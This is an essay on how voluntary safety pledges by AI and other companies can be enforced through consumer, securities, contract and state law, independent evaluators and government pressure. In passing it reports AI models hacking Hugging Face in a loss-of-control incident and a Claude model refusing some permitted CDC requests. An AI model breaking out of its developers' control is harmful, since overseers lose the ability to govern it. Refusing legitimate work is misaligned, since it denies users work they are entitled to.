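A clothing brand that broke the Bangladesh Accord could face binding arbitration because it had signed a contract with unions. Companies that signed the Paris Call or the Seoul commitments made no such contract, so anyone who wants to hold them to their pledges must find a law that breaking the pledge would violate. In the United States, federal agencies enforce many of the laws most likely to apply. An administration that never wanted a pledge kept does not need to release the company from it, because its agencies can decline to bring a case. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts will generally not review such decisions.

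When the home government is indifferent or hostile to a pledge, enforcement depends much more on private plaintiffs, individual states, foreign bodies and outside assessors. Government support doesn't guarantee a remedy for a broken pledge, though, since even the White House accord has no stated penalty.

### Misleading the public

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a policy the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and it matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead. It can therefore treat a broken public promise as deception, and has often done so with privacy policies.

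In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking an earlier settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over its privacy promises. The FTC could demand such a sum only because Facebook was already under an order. For a first offence under section 5 of the FTC Act, the agency can usually get an order to stop, but no fine. Private citizens cannot sue under section 5.

The FTC has enforced a voluntary pledge backed by a foreign government. Under the Safe Harbor arrangement of 2000, American companies could receive personal data from Europe if they publicly promised to follow its privacy principles. In 2011 the FTC charged Google with breaking that promise when it launched its social network Buzz, and Google settled. But the US government had negotiated Safe Harbor and told the Europeans it would enforce it, and no one in that government has given a similar assurance about the Seoul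 commitments.

The FTC's recent conduct suggests it has little interest in bringing such cases. In December 2025 it cited the administration's AI policy when it set aside its order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake reviews. In July 2026 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

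US states have their own consumer-protection laws, and California's produced the best-known case on corporate responsibility claims. In 1998 an activist, Marc Kasky, sued Nike over press releases and letters to universities in which it had responded to reports of abuse in the Asian factories that made its shoes by defending its suppliers' pay and working conditions. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that these statements could count as commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to likely customers. The First Amendment does not protect false commercial speech. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without a decision, and Nike settled in 2003 for $1.5 million, paid to a factory-monitoring group, so no court ruled on whether its statements were false.

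Kasky did not claim that Nike had caused him any loss, and California law did not then require him to. Since voters changed the law in 2004, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the deception. The state's attorney general can still sue without showing such a loss.

Nike had also made claims about existing conditions, while a pledge describes what a company will do later. A broken pledge is not necessarily a lie, since the company may have meant it at the time. A company takes a greater legal risk when it reports that it is keeping its pledge, because a plaintiff can compare that statement with the facts.

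### Misleading investors

Shareholders can sue under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, without waiting for the government. They must show that the company made a false or misleading statement about something important to investors, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on the statement, and that they lost money when the truth came out.

Many cases about corporate values fail early because courts treat the statements as "puffery", meaning they are so vague or aspirational that no reasonable investor would rely on them. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an investigation into his relationship with a contractor and his expense reports. Shareholders argued that his conduct had made the company's ethics code misleading. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case, reasoning that such a code sets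 out how people should behave but does not guarantee that they will.

Lawsuits over specific safety claims can fare better. Massey Energy, a coal company, had told investors that its safety record was improving, citing accident rates. After an explosion killed 29 miners at one of its mines in 2010, a judge let the shareholders' suit proceed, and it ended in a $265 million settlement.

By this standard, much of the Seoul text is too vague to support a fraud claim, because it uses qualifiers like "as appropriate" and leaves thresholds to each company. A company's own safety framework is a better basis for a claim if it specifies a test, a threshold and a consequence. The best basis would be a false statement in an annual report that the company had followed its framework.

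A stock market listing makes these suits easier to bring. Rule 10b-5 also covers private companies, but each investor in one generally has to prove that they relied on a statement. Shareholders in a widely traded company can usually ask a court to presume that the share price reflected the statement, which makes a class action practical. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia were already listed when they signed the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic went public in November 2026.

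A company that sells new shares to the public also faces a stricter rule, which lets buyers of those shares sue over an important falsehood in its registration statement without proving that the company intended to mislead them. A safe harbour protects many forecasts that carry proper warnings, but it does not cover those made in an initial public offering.

Securities law compensates investors, not the people a dangerous model might hurt. If a company breaks a safety pledge and its share price rises because it has beaten a rival to market, its shareholders have no loss to recover.

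### Why workers could not sue on Wal-Mart's code

A contract requires each side to give or promise something in return for the other's promise. Someone outside the contract can sometimes enforce it, but only if the parties intended one of its promises to benefit that person.

Wal-Mart's supply contracts contained a code of labour standards, which the suppliers agreed to follow and Wal-Mart said it would enforce through monitoring. Employees of suppliers in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua argued that this amounted to a promise to protect them, which Wal-Mart had broken.

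In *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009), the federal appeals court rejected the workers' claim. The suppliers had made promises to Wal-Mart, but Wal-Mart had only reserved a right to inspect them. The contracts let it cancel orders if a supplier broke the code but set no consequence if Wal-Mart failed to inspect. Judge Ronald Gould therefore wrote that Wal-Mart "made no promise to monitor the suppliers" (opinion on FindLaw), so the workers had no such promise to enforce. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the trial judge had also dismissed a claim that Wal-Mart broke California's consumer law by advertising that it used only responsible suppliers.

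The Seoul commitments are an even weaker basis for a contract claim. The Wal-Mart workers could at least point to a binding contract, whereas the AI companies received nothing in exchange for signing. American courts occasionally enforce a promise made without an exchange if someone reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. A testing organisation that hired staff because a company promised it access might have such a claim, but a member of the public who merely felt safer would not.

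A customer can still insist that a pledge be written into a contract. A foreign health service that buys an AI system could require the supplier to follow its own published safety framework, and could cancel the purchase if it did not. A host government could do this without Washington's help if it were a large enough customer for the company to accept the terms.

### When a state turns the promise into a duty

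California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, comes closest to making the Seoul promises law in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The act requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its most capable models, according to the text published by Sidley, a law firm. A large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million, and the act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

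The developer must also follow the framework it publishes. It must report on each new frontier model before releasing it, notify the state of critical safety incidents, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. Only the state attorney general can seek a civil penalty, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains. The act also protects employees who report serious dangers.

Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. A California Legislature analysis lists the changes:

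- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Meta earned that much in less than three minutes in 2025.
- They exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.
- They narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.
- They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.
- They let companies keep risk assessments of models for internal use out of public view, though the state's emergency services office receives confidential summaries.

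When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, SB 53 did not cover the attack, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This is probably because the act's narrower definition counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, called leaving out such hacks a mistake.

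The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has nevertheless opened a formal investigation into the hack. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). His department also enforces other Californian laws, so it may be able to act despite the gap in SB 53.

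A firm's duty to follow its own framework may prove more useful than the incident rules. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported this as a possible violation of the act. Before 2026, the same complaint would have embarrassed OpenAI, but officials would have had no grounds to respond.

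SB 53's main weakness is that each company writes its own framework and can rewrite it. The company must publish a major change within 30 days and give its reasons, but it does not need permission. A company that drops an inconvenient threshold before releasing a model may therefore comply with the law while abandoning what it promised in Seoul.

### Can Washington override California?

By early December 2026 the federal government had not overridden SB 53, though it had tried several ways to curb state AI laws. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge such laws. It also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The FTC proposed its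 policy statement in July.

Broadband Breakfast points out that none of these is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel a state law. This is broadly true of the order and the policy statement, since a state law normally gives way only to the Constitution, a federal statute or treaty, or a regulation that Congress has authorised. But pressure can weaken a state law without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had decided the suits that xAI and the Justice Department brought against it.

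A federal statute would be a more serious threat to SB 53. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would suspend certain state laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares, cover these subjects.

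In November Trahan proposed a version that would let states keep rules stricter than the federal ones. Its chances in the House improve when Democrats take control in January 2027, but it would still need to pass the Senate and get the president's signature.

### Complaints under the OECD guidelines

About 50 governments, including the United States, have adopted the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The guidelines ask companies to look for and prevent harm their business may cause. Each government must run a National Contact Point, an office that hears complaints about companies. Anyone with a genuine interest can complain, including a union or a campaign group.

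If the complaint is serious and has some evidence behind it, the office offers to mediate. If mediation fails, the office publishes a statement, which in some countries includes a finding on whether the company broke the guidelines. It cannot fine the company or order it to pay compensation. Because the office applies the guidelines rather than the pledge, a broken pledge is at most evidence that the company did not take proper care.

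The British office decided one of the best-known complaints in 2009. Survival International, a campaign group, had accused Vedanta, a London-based mining company, of planning a mine in eastern India without properly consulting the Dongria Kondh people who lived there. Vedanta largely refused to take part, and the office found that it had broken the guidelines. Vedanta rejected the finding and kept trying to open the mine. The Church of England sold its shares in the company in February 2010, and the Indian government refused permission for the mine that August. The complaint was only one part of a long campaign, so it is hard to say how much it contributed to either decision.

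Vedanta's case is also unusual. In 2015, OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, reviewed 15 years of complaints and found that only 1% had directly improved conditions for the people affected.

This system is useful for a pledge that Washington dislikes because a complaint normally goes to the country where the problem arose. Britain's office could consider harm that an American company's model caused in Britain. But if the complaint concerns a decision made in California, the American office may take the lead. That office is part of the State Department and offers mediation, but it does not rule on whether a company broke the guidelines.

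### Assessors inside the company

All these routes depend on someone outside the company finding out that it broke its promise. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators access much like an employee's. The two companies have since carried this out rather differently.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants to close the gap between what it knows about its systems and what evaluators know. METR will publish its results, and evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them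 to remove some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

METR soon used its right to disagree. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the danger that AI might automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The Seoul commitments leave this kind of judgement to each company, and here an outsider publicly questioned it.

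The same work also showed how much evidence a company can withhold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could tell readers about the redactions and which of its conclusions depended on the missing evidence, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

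OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The agreements give less access than Altman's promise implied. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff, whom OpenAI had to approve, have six weeks to review the company's tests for problems such as deception, and OpenAI decides whether they can see more.

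The rules on publishing matter most for enforcement. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and it is not allowed to publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report. Apollo Research, which has six people at OpenAI for four months, secured the right to explain its limits publicly (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report any refusal to confirm.

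In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

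*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) raises a harsher objection that applies to both companies. It argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. Both points are fair, and METR lacks the legal powers of a bank examiner, the comparison Amodei offered. But METR's published disagreement in November suggests that it is willing to displease its host. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after a critical report, it would at least have to do so in public.

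An assessor cannot impose a penalty, but people who can may use its report as evidence. If METR found that a company had released a model against its own framework, California's attorney general and the company's shareholders would have a much stronger case. A Global Network Initiative assessment is less useful to them because most of it stays confidential.

### What would happen if a company broke one clause?

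The UK government's Seoul text includes a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks remain intolerable. In a hypothetical case, a publicly traded American signatory has published a framework that treats serious help with making a biological weapon as intolerable. Its tests show that a new model gives such help, and the model's safeguards don't work reliably. A rival is about to launch a similar model, so the company releases its own in the United States and Britain. Nobody has yet been harmed.

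| Who might act | Main obstacle | Likely end |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | The administration favours fast development | No case; at best, an order without a fine |
| Customers, under California's consumer law | They must have lost money because they believed the promise | Dismissal, or a small settlement with paying users |
| Shareholders | The share price must fall when the truth comes out | Nothing if the price holds; otherwise perhaps a settlement years later |
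| Anyone claiming breach of contract | The company promised nothing in exchange for anything | Early dismissal |
| California's attorney general, under SB 53 | The company may have changed its framework first | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| A campaign group, through Britain's National Contact Point | The office cannot compel the company to do anything | A critical statement, perhaps a year or more later |
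| An outside assessor | The company controls access and some of what the assessor publishes | A warning to the board and perhaps the public, but no power to stop the release |

California has the best legal case, because SB 53 makes it illegal for a developer to ignore its published framework, even if no one is hurt. The penalty alone is too small to deter a large developer, but a finding against the company could also help shareholders and worry business customers. If the company also sold the model in the European Union, the Commission could restrict sales there under the AI Act.

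The pledge would be much harder to enforce if the company kept the model for its own researchers. The company would still have broken its promise not to "develop" such a model, but there would be no customers to mislead, and the public would not see the risk assessment. An assessor with Transluce's terms could tell the board committee but could not publish its results. The person most likely to expose the breach would be an employee, whom SB 53 protects for reporting a serious danger to the authorities. An assessor working alongside that employee might not have the same protection, because legislators removed contractors from the bill.

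## How can a home government punish or discourage a firm that goes further?

No general American law forbids companies to sign international safety pledges, so an administration that wants to discourage such pledges has to use powers it holds for other purposes, such as competition law, consumer protection and military purchasing. In August 2019, for example, the US Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry into four carmakers that had agreed with California to cut emissions faster than President Trump wanted. A company can also get into legal trouble for breaking a promise. A government can turn customers against a company without relying on any law, as the Chinese authorities did with clothing brands in 2021.

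### Four carmakers and the Antitrust Division

On 25 July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen reached a voluntary deal with the California Air Resources Board, the state's pollution regulator. They agreed to cut the average greenhouse gas emissions of their new cars nationwide by about 3.7% a year for model years 2022 to 2026. The Trump administration was proposing a weaker federal standard, frozen at its 2020 level, partly because it thought stricter rules would make cars too expensive.

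Trump attacked the companies on Twitter on 21 August. In *Testimony of John W. Elias* (2020), Elias, a career lawyer at the department who appeared under subpoena, told Congress that the department began its inquiry the day after the tweets. In September the administration told California that the deal appeared unlawful, and ruled that the state could not set its own emission standards.

The antitrust inquiry relied on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Makan Delrahim, the head of the Antitrust Division, argued publicly that a good cause does not excuse rivals who agree to limit competition. He was right about the law, and buyers could have been harmed if the four companies had secretly agreed to sell only cleaner, more expensive cars. But the companies had negotiated with a regulator and announced the result, and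 antitrust law generally protects companies that petition a government together.

The department denied acting for political reasons. Its spokeswoman said that it "strongly disagrees" with Elias's account of the division's conduct, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2020). In February 2020 the department told the companies that it had closed the inquiry without taking action (Shepardson, 2020, *U.S. ends antitrust probe of four automakers over California emissions deal*), but its later written answers to the Senate still referred to an ongoing investigation. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse called the department's replies "incomplete to misleading" in a letter published by his office, and asked the department's inspector general to look into the matter.

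The DOJ inspector general examined whether senior officials had exerted improper political influence, and released the *Preliminary Review of Allegations* (2024) more than four years after the inquiry closed. The timing Elias described is suspicious but does not prove a motive. The deal was only four weeks old when Trump tweeted, so an antitrust official could have become interested in it independently.

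None of the four carmakers abandoned the deal. In August 2020 they signed binding versions of it with California, and so did Volvo Cars. The inquiry may still have discouraged others. The New York Times reported in August 2019 that Mercedes-Benz was preparing to join, but the company never did. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the administration in October 2019 in the litigation over California's powers.

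Of the four companies, only Ford was dealing with its home government, since the other three were German or Japanese. Ford later signed the Glasgow declaration, but under a friendlier administration.

### Why American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Pressure on American banks had a much larger effect, though no court found that the banks had broken competition law. The finance arm of the United Nations Environment Programme launched the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021 with 43 banks. Members promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investment to net zero by 2050, and had to publish interim targets, which each bank set for itself. The six largest American banks all joined.

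In October 2022, 19 state attorneys general sent the six banks civil investigative demands, which are legal orders to hand over documents before any lawsuit. The attorneys general accused the banks of acting together, under the guidance of the United Nations, to deny credit to fossil fuel companies. Republicans in Congress investigated similar alliances of investors as possible cartels. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had conspired to reduce coal production. The states cited the firms' membership in climate groups as part of the evidence.

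Goldman Sachs left the banking alliance nine days after that lawsuit. Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase had all followed by 7 January 2025, and Canada's largest banks left soon after. The remaining members loosened the rules in April, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer, and the alliance closed in October.

The American banks mostly said they would pursue climate goals on their own, and did not blame the investigations. Lending to oil and gas companies had also become more attractive since 2021. But commercial reasons alone are unlikely to explain why six competitors left within about a month, just after a presidential election and a lawsuit against investors in similar groups. Besides leaving the group, Wells Fargo dropped its 2050 target for the emissions it financed in February 2025.

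The banks left while President Biden was still in office, and his Treasury Department had published principles supporting net-zero finance. The pressure came from states, members of Congress and the prospect of a new administration. A company can therefore have its national government's approval and still face investigation at home.

### The Federal Trade Commission's letter

On 21 August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, wrote to 13 technology companies, including Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Signal and X. He warned that they might break American law if they censored Americans or weakened their privacy to satisfy a foreign government. The foreign laws that worried him included the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act and Investigatory Powers Act. He was concerned that companies would find it simplest to apply the strictest country's rules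 everywhere.

Ferguson relied on the same ban on unfair or deceptive practices that can apply to a broken pledge. A company that promises secure messages and then weakens their encryption for a foreign government may be deceiving its users. His argument about speech is harder to support. A company does not deceive anyone by removing posts under a rule it has published. To call the removal unfair, the FTC would have to show that it causes substantial injury that users cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the benefits. The Supreme Court also said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to include in its feeds.

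Apple faced the conflict over privacy months before Ferguson wrote. Early in 2025 Britain secretly ordered it to provide access to encrypted backups, reportedly including those of users abroad. In February Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users instead of building a way in. The American government took Apple's side, and on 18 August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand.

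The FTC letter could both help and hinder companies that go further than their government. A member of the Global Network Initiative can cite the FTC's warning when it refuses a foreign demand for private data. But a platform that removes extremist posts worldwide under the Christchurch Call might worry that the FTC will see it as censoring for a foreign government, even though the United States joined the Call in 2021. Ferguson wrote about compliance with foreign laws and demands, and did not say that a voluntary pledge was illegal. The letter imposed no penalty, but a company's lawyers would have to take it into account.

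### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government went much further against Anthropic in 2026, in a dispute over the company's limits on the use of its products, not over an international pledge. The case shows what a government can do to a company that sells to it.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company argued that Claude was not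 reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for AI's surveillance capabilities.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

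One of these, section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military information systems. It addresses the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" such a system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, can apply to contracts across the government. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers, a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. That order covered only intelligence contracts.

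In a four-page memorandum setting out the department's reasons, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that the company had sought restrictions beyond those in the law and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The company's supporters may dismiss the first concern too quickly. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that armed forces face uncertainty if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

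Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the two laws have different routes for review. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and denied it a fair procedure. She found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The government had also undermined its own claim that the company was dangerous. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic about a new contract, saying "we are very close here", and agencies later discussed using the company's Mythos model for sensitive work.

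Judge Lin struck down the section 3252 designation and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on business with contractors. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, and the majority rejected the claim of retaliation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

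The two rulings conflict on retaliation, but their findings about the technology are easier to reconcile. A model can refuse a task because of its training even if nobody at Anthropic can access it. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. But ordinary unreliability would be a better reason to test the model or buy another one than to treat its maker as a potential saboteur.

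The designation upheld in Washington stands unless a court or the government changes it, but the litigation continues. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, according to Morse (2026) in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* He expected the full court to grant it because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. An appeal from the San Francisco case also remained open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

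Congress may also change the rules. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an account of a July hearing, reported that a defence bill contained language barring the government from designating a domestic company merely because it declined contract terms.

Anthropic kept its two restrictions and told the courts that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in contracts as a result. It also warned investors in its prospectus that government actions and attitudes could reduce revenue and harm its reputation (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Yet the company signed the White House safety accord four days after its defeat in Washington, so the government was accepting its promises on one set of safety limits while punishing it over another.

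The penalty also helped competitors. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the concerns Anthropic did, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the February break. A company considering a similar restriction now risks losing both the government's business and a place in the market to a less demanding rival.

### The campaign over Xinjiang cotton

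The Chinese authorities used public opinion against companies that had distanced themselves from cotton grown in Xinjiang, a region in western China where researchers and foreign governments had reported forced labour among Uyghurs and other minorities. The Better Cotton Initiative, an industry-backed body that certifies cotton farming, stopped its work there in 2020 because it could not make credible checks. The Swedish clothing chain H&M said that year it was deeply concerned by the reports and would stop sourcing cotton from the region.

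Little happened until 22 March 2021, when the European Union, Britain, Canada and the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese officials over Xinjiang. Two days later the Communist Youth League, a branch of the ruling party, attacked H&M's old statement on social media, and state media joined in. Online retailers removed H&M's products, map services stopped displaying its shops, landlords closed some of them, and Chinese celebrities ended their contracts with the brand.

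The authorities did not need a legal basis because they could present the campaign as the choice of patriotic consumers. Officials called the allegations of forced labour in Xinjiang lies and said that foreign companies should not politicise business. Many shoppers were no doubt sincere, but they could not have removed shops from maps themselves, and the coordinated response would have been difficult without official approval.

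H&M's sales in China fell by roughly a quarter in the three months to May 2021, compared with the same period in 2020, when the pandemic had already hurt trade. The company said it wanted to regain the trust of Chinese customers and did not publicly renounce its position on Xinjiang. Its products returned to Tmall, a large Chinese online marketplace, in August 2022.

Anta, a Chinese sportswear company, is a better example of pressure at home than H&M, for which China was a host country. Anta belonged to the Better Cotton Initiative. On the day the campaign began, it announced that it would leave the initiative and keep buying Xinjiang cotton. Its revenue in the first half of 2021 was more than 50% higher than a year earlier. Part of that increase came from the recovery from the pandemic, but Anta had more to gain from leaving than from staying.

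China later developed formal penalties as well. In February 2025 it put PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein and an early supporter of the Bangladesh factory safety agreement, on its "unreliable entity" list after accusing the company of boycotting Xinjiang cotton. A US law in force since June 2022 bars imports of goods from Xinjiang unless the importer proves they were made without forced labour. A clothing company that sells in both countries may therefore be unable to satisfy both governments.

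### Can governments justify the pressure?

Governments have a reasonable claim to make foreign policy without competition from companies. If a government refuses a declaration to gain something in negotiations, its largest companies may weaken its position by signing. In the United States, the Logan Act of 1799 prohibits unauthorised citizens from dealing with foreign governments to influence their disputes with the United States or defeat American measures. Prosecutors have brought only two cases under it, both before the Civil War, and won neither. A company's promise to test its own products is also very different from secret diplomacy.

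Congress's approach to foreign boycotts is easier to defend than an inquiry that begins the day after a president's tweets. Since 1977, American law has barred companies from taking part in foreign boycotts that the United States does not support, such as the Arab League's boycott of Israel. Congress defined the prohibited conduct, published the penalties and gave companies a chance to comply.

The argument about collusion also has merit. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. Volkswagen and BMW, both parties to the California deal, had thus used technical cooperation to keep pollution controls weaker than they might have been.

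A regulator should look at what each agreement restricts. A promise to publish test results leaves companies free to compete. A joint promise to delay new AI models would carry a greater legal risk, even if safety were the real motive, because it would limit what customers could buy. The net-zero alliance fell between the two, because each bank set its own targets but all accepted a common aim that could reduce lending to particular industries.

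The democratic objection is that Americans did not choose the people making the rules. Nobody elected the executives who signed the Christchurch Call, and Americans could not vote for Ardern or Macron. If Facebook applied the same content rule everywhere, Americans would live under a policy that their elected government had declined to endorse. If every large platform adopted the rule, they might have no practical alternative. Ferguson's concern about foreign censorship has the same basis, and it is stronger when a foreign law backs the rule, because the company may then be unable to drop it.

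A government's refusal to sign a pledge does not forbid its citizens or companies to do what the pledge recommends. Facebook would still have rules about livestreams without the Christchurch Call, and nobody would have voted for those either. By signing, a company makes one of its private decisions public, and its home legislature can still override that decision within constitutional limits. This answers the objection to voluntary commitments fairly well, but it does not make powerful companies accountable to their users.

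The democratic objection is strongest in military purchasing, because elected leaders are responsible for the armed forces and a supplier should not command them. This justifies letting the government refuse Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, but it does not justify forbidding a military contractor to buy Claude for work unrelated to the military, as Hegseth tried to do. The Chinese government can still object to foreign interference, but it cannot make the democratic argument in the same way, because its citizens did not choose it in a competitive election.

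### How often does pressure occur?

Most of the companies that went further than their home governments suffered no known penalty:

| Measure | Firms facing a reluctant or hostile home government | Known response at home |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Call, 2018 | Microsoft, Google and other American firms | No penalty |
| Christchurch Call, 2019 | Five American platforms | "Tech bias" complaints initiative, but no penalty for signing |
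| California emissions deal, 2019 | Ford | Antitrust inquiry, closed without action |
| Better Cotton Initiative, 2021 | Anta | Public campaign against critics of Xinjiang cotton; Anta left |
| Glasgow cars declaration, 2021 | Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz, BYD | No penalty |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance, 2022–2025 | Six American banks, under pressure from states and Congress | Investigations; all six left |
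| Seoul commitments, from 2025 | American AI developers | No penalty |
| EU code of practice for AI, 2025 | American AI developers | Washington put pressure on Brussels; no penalty for signatories |
| Anthropic's military limits, 2026 | Anthropic | Federal ban and supply-chain-risk designations; litigation continues |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Anthropic | No penalty reported by early December |

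These cases can't show how often governments retaliate, since some were included because a government did. They do suggest what provokes retaliation. Signing the Paris Call committed companies to little that the US government could notice. The California deal interfered with the administration's attempt to change a federal policy, and Anthropic's limits interfered with what the Pentagon wanted to buy. Brands' old statements about Xinjiang cotton became dangerous for them only when foreign sanctions turned the statements into a diplomatic issue.

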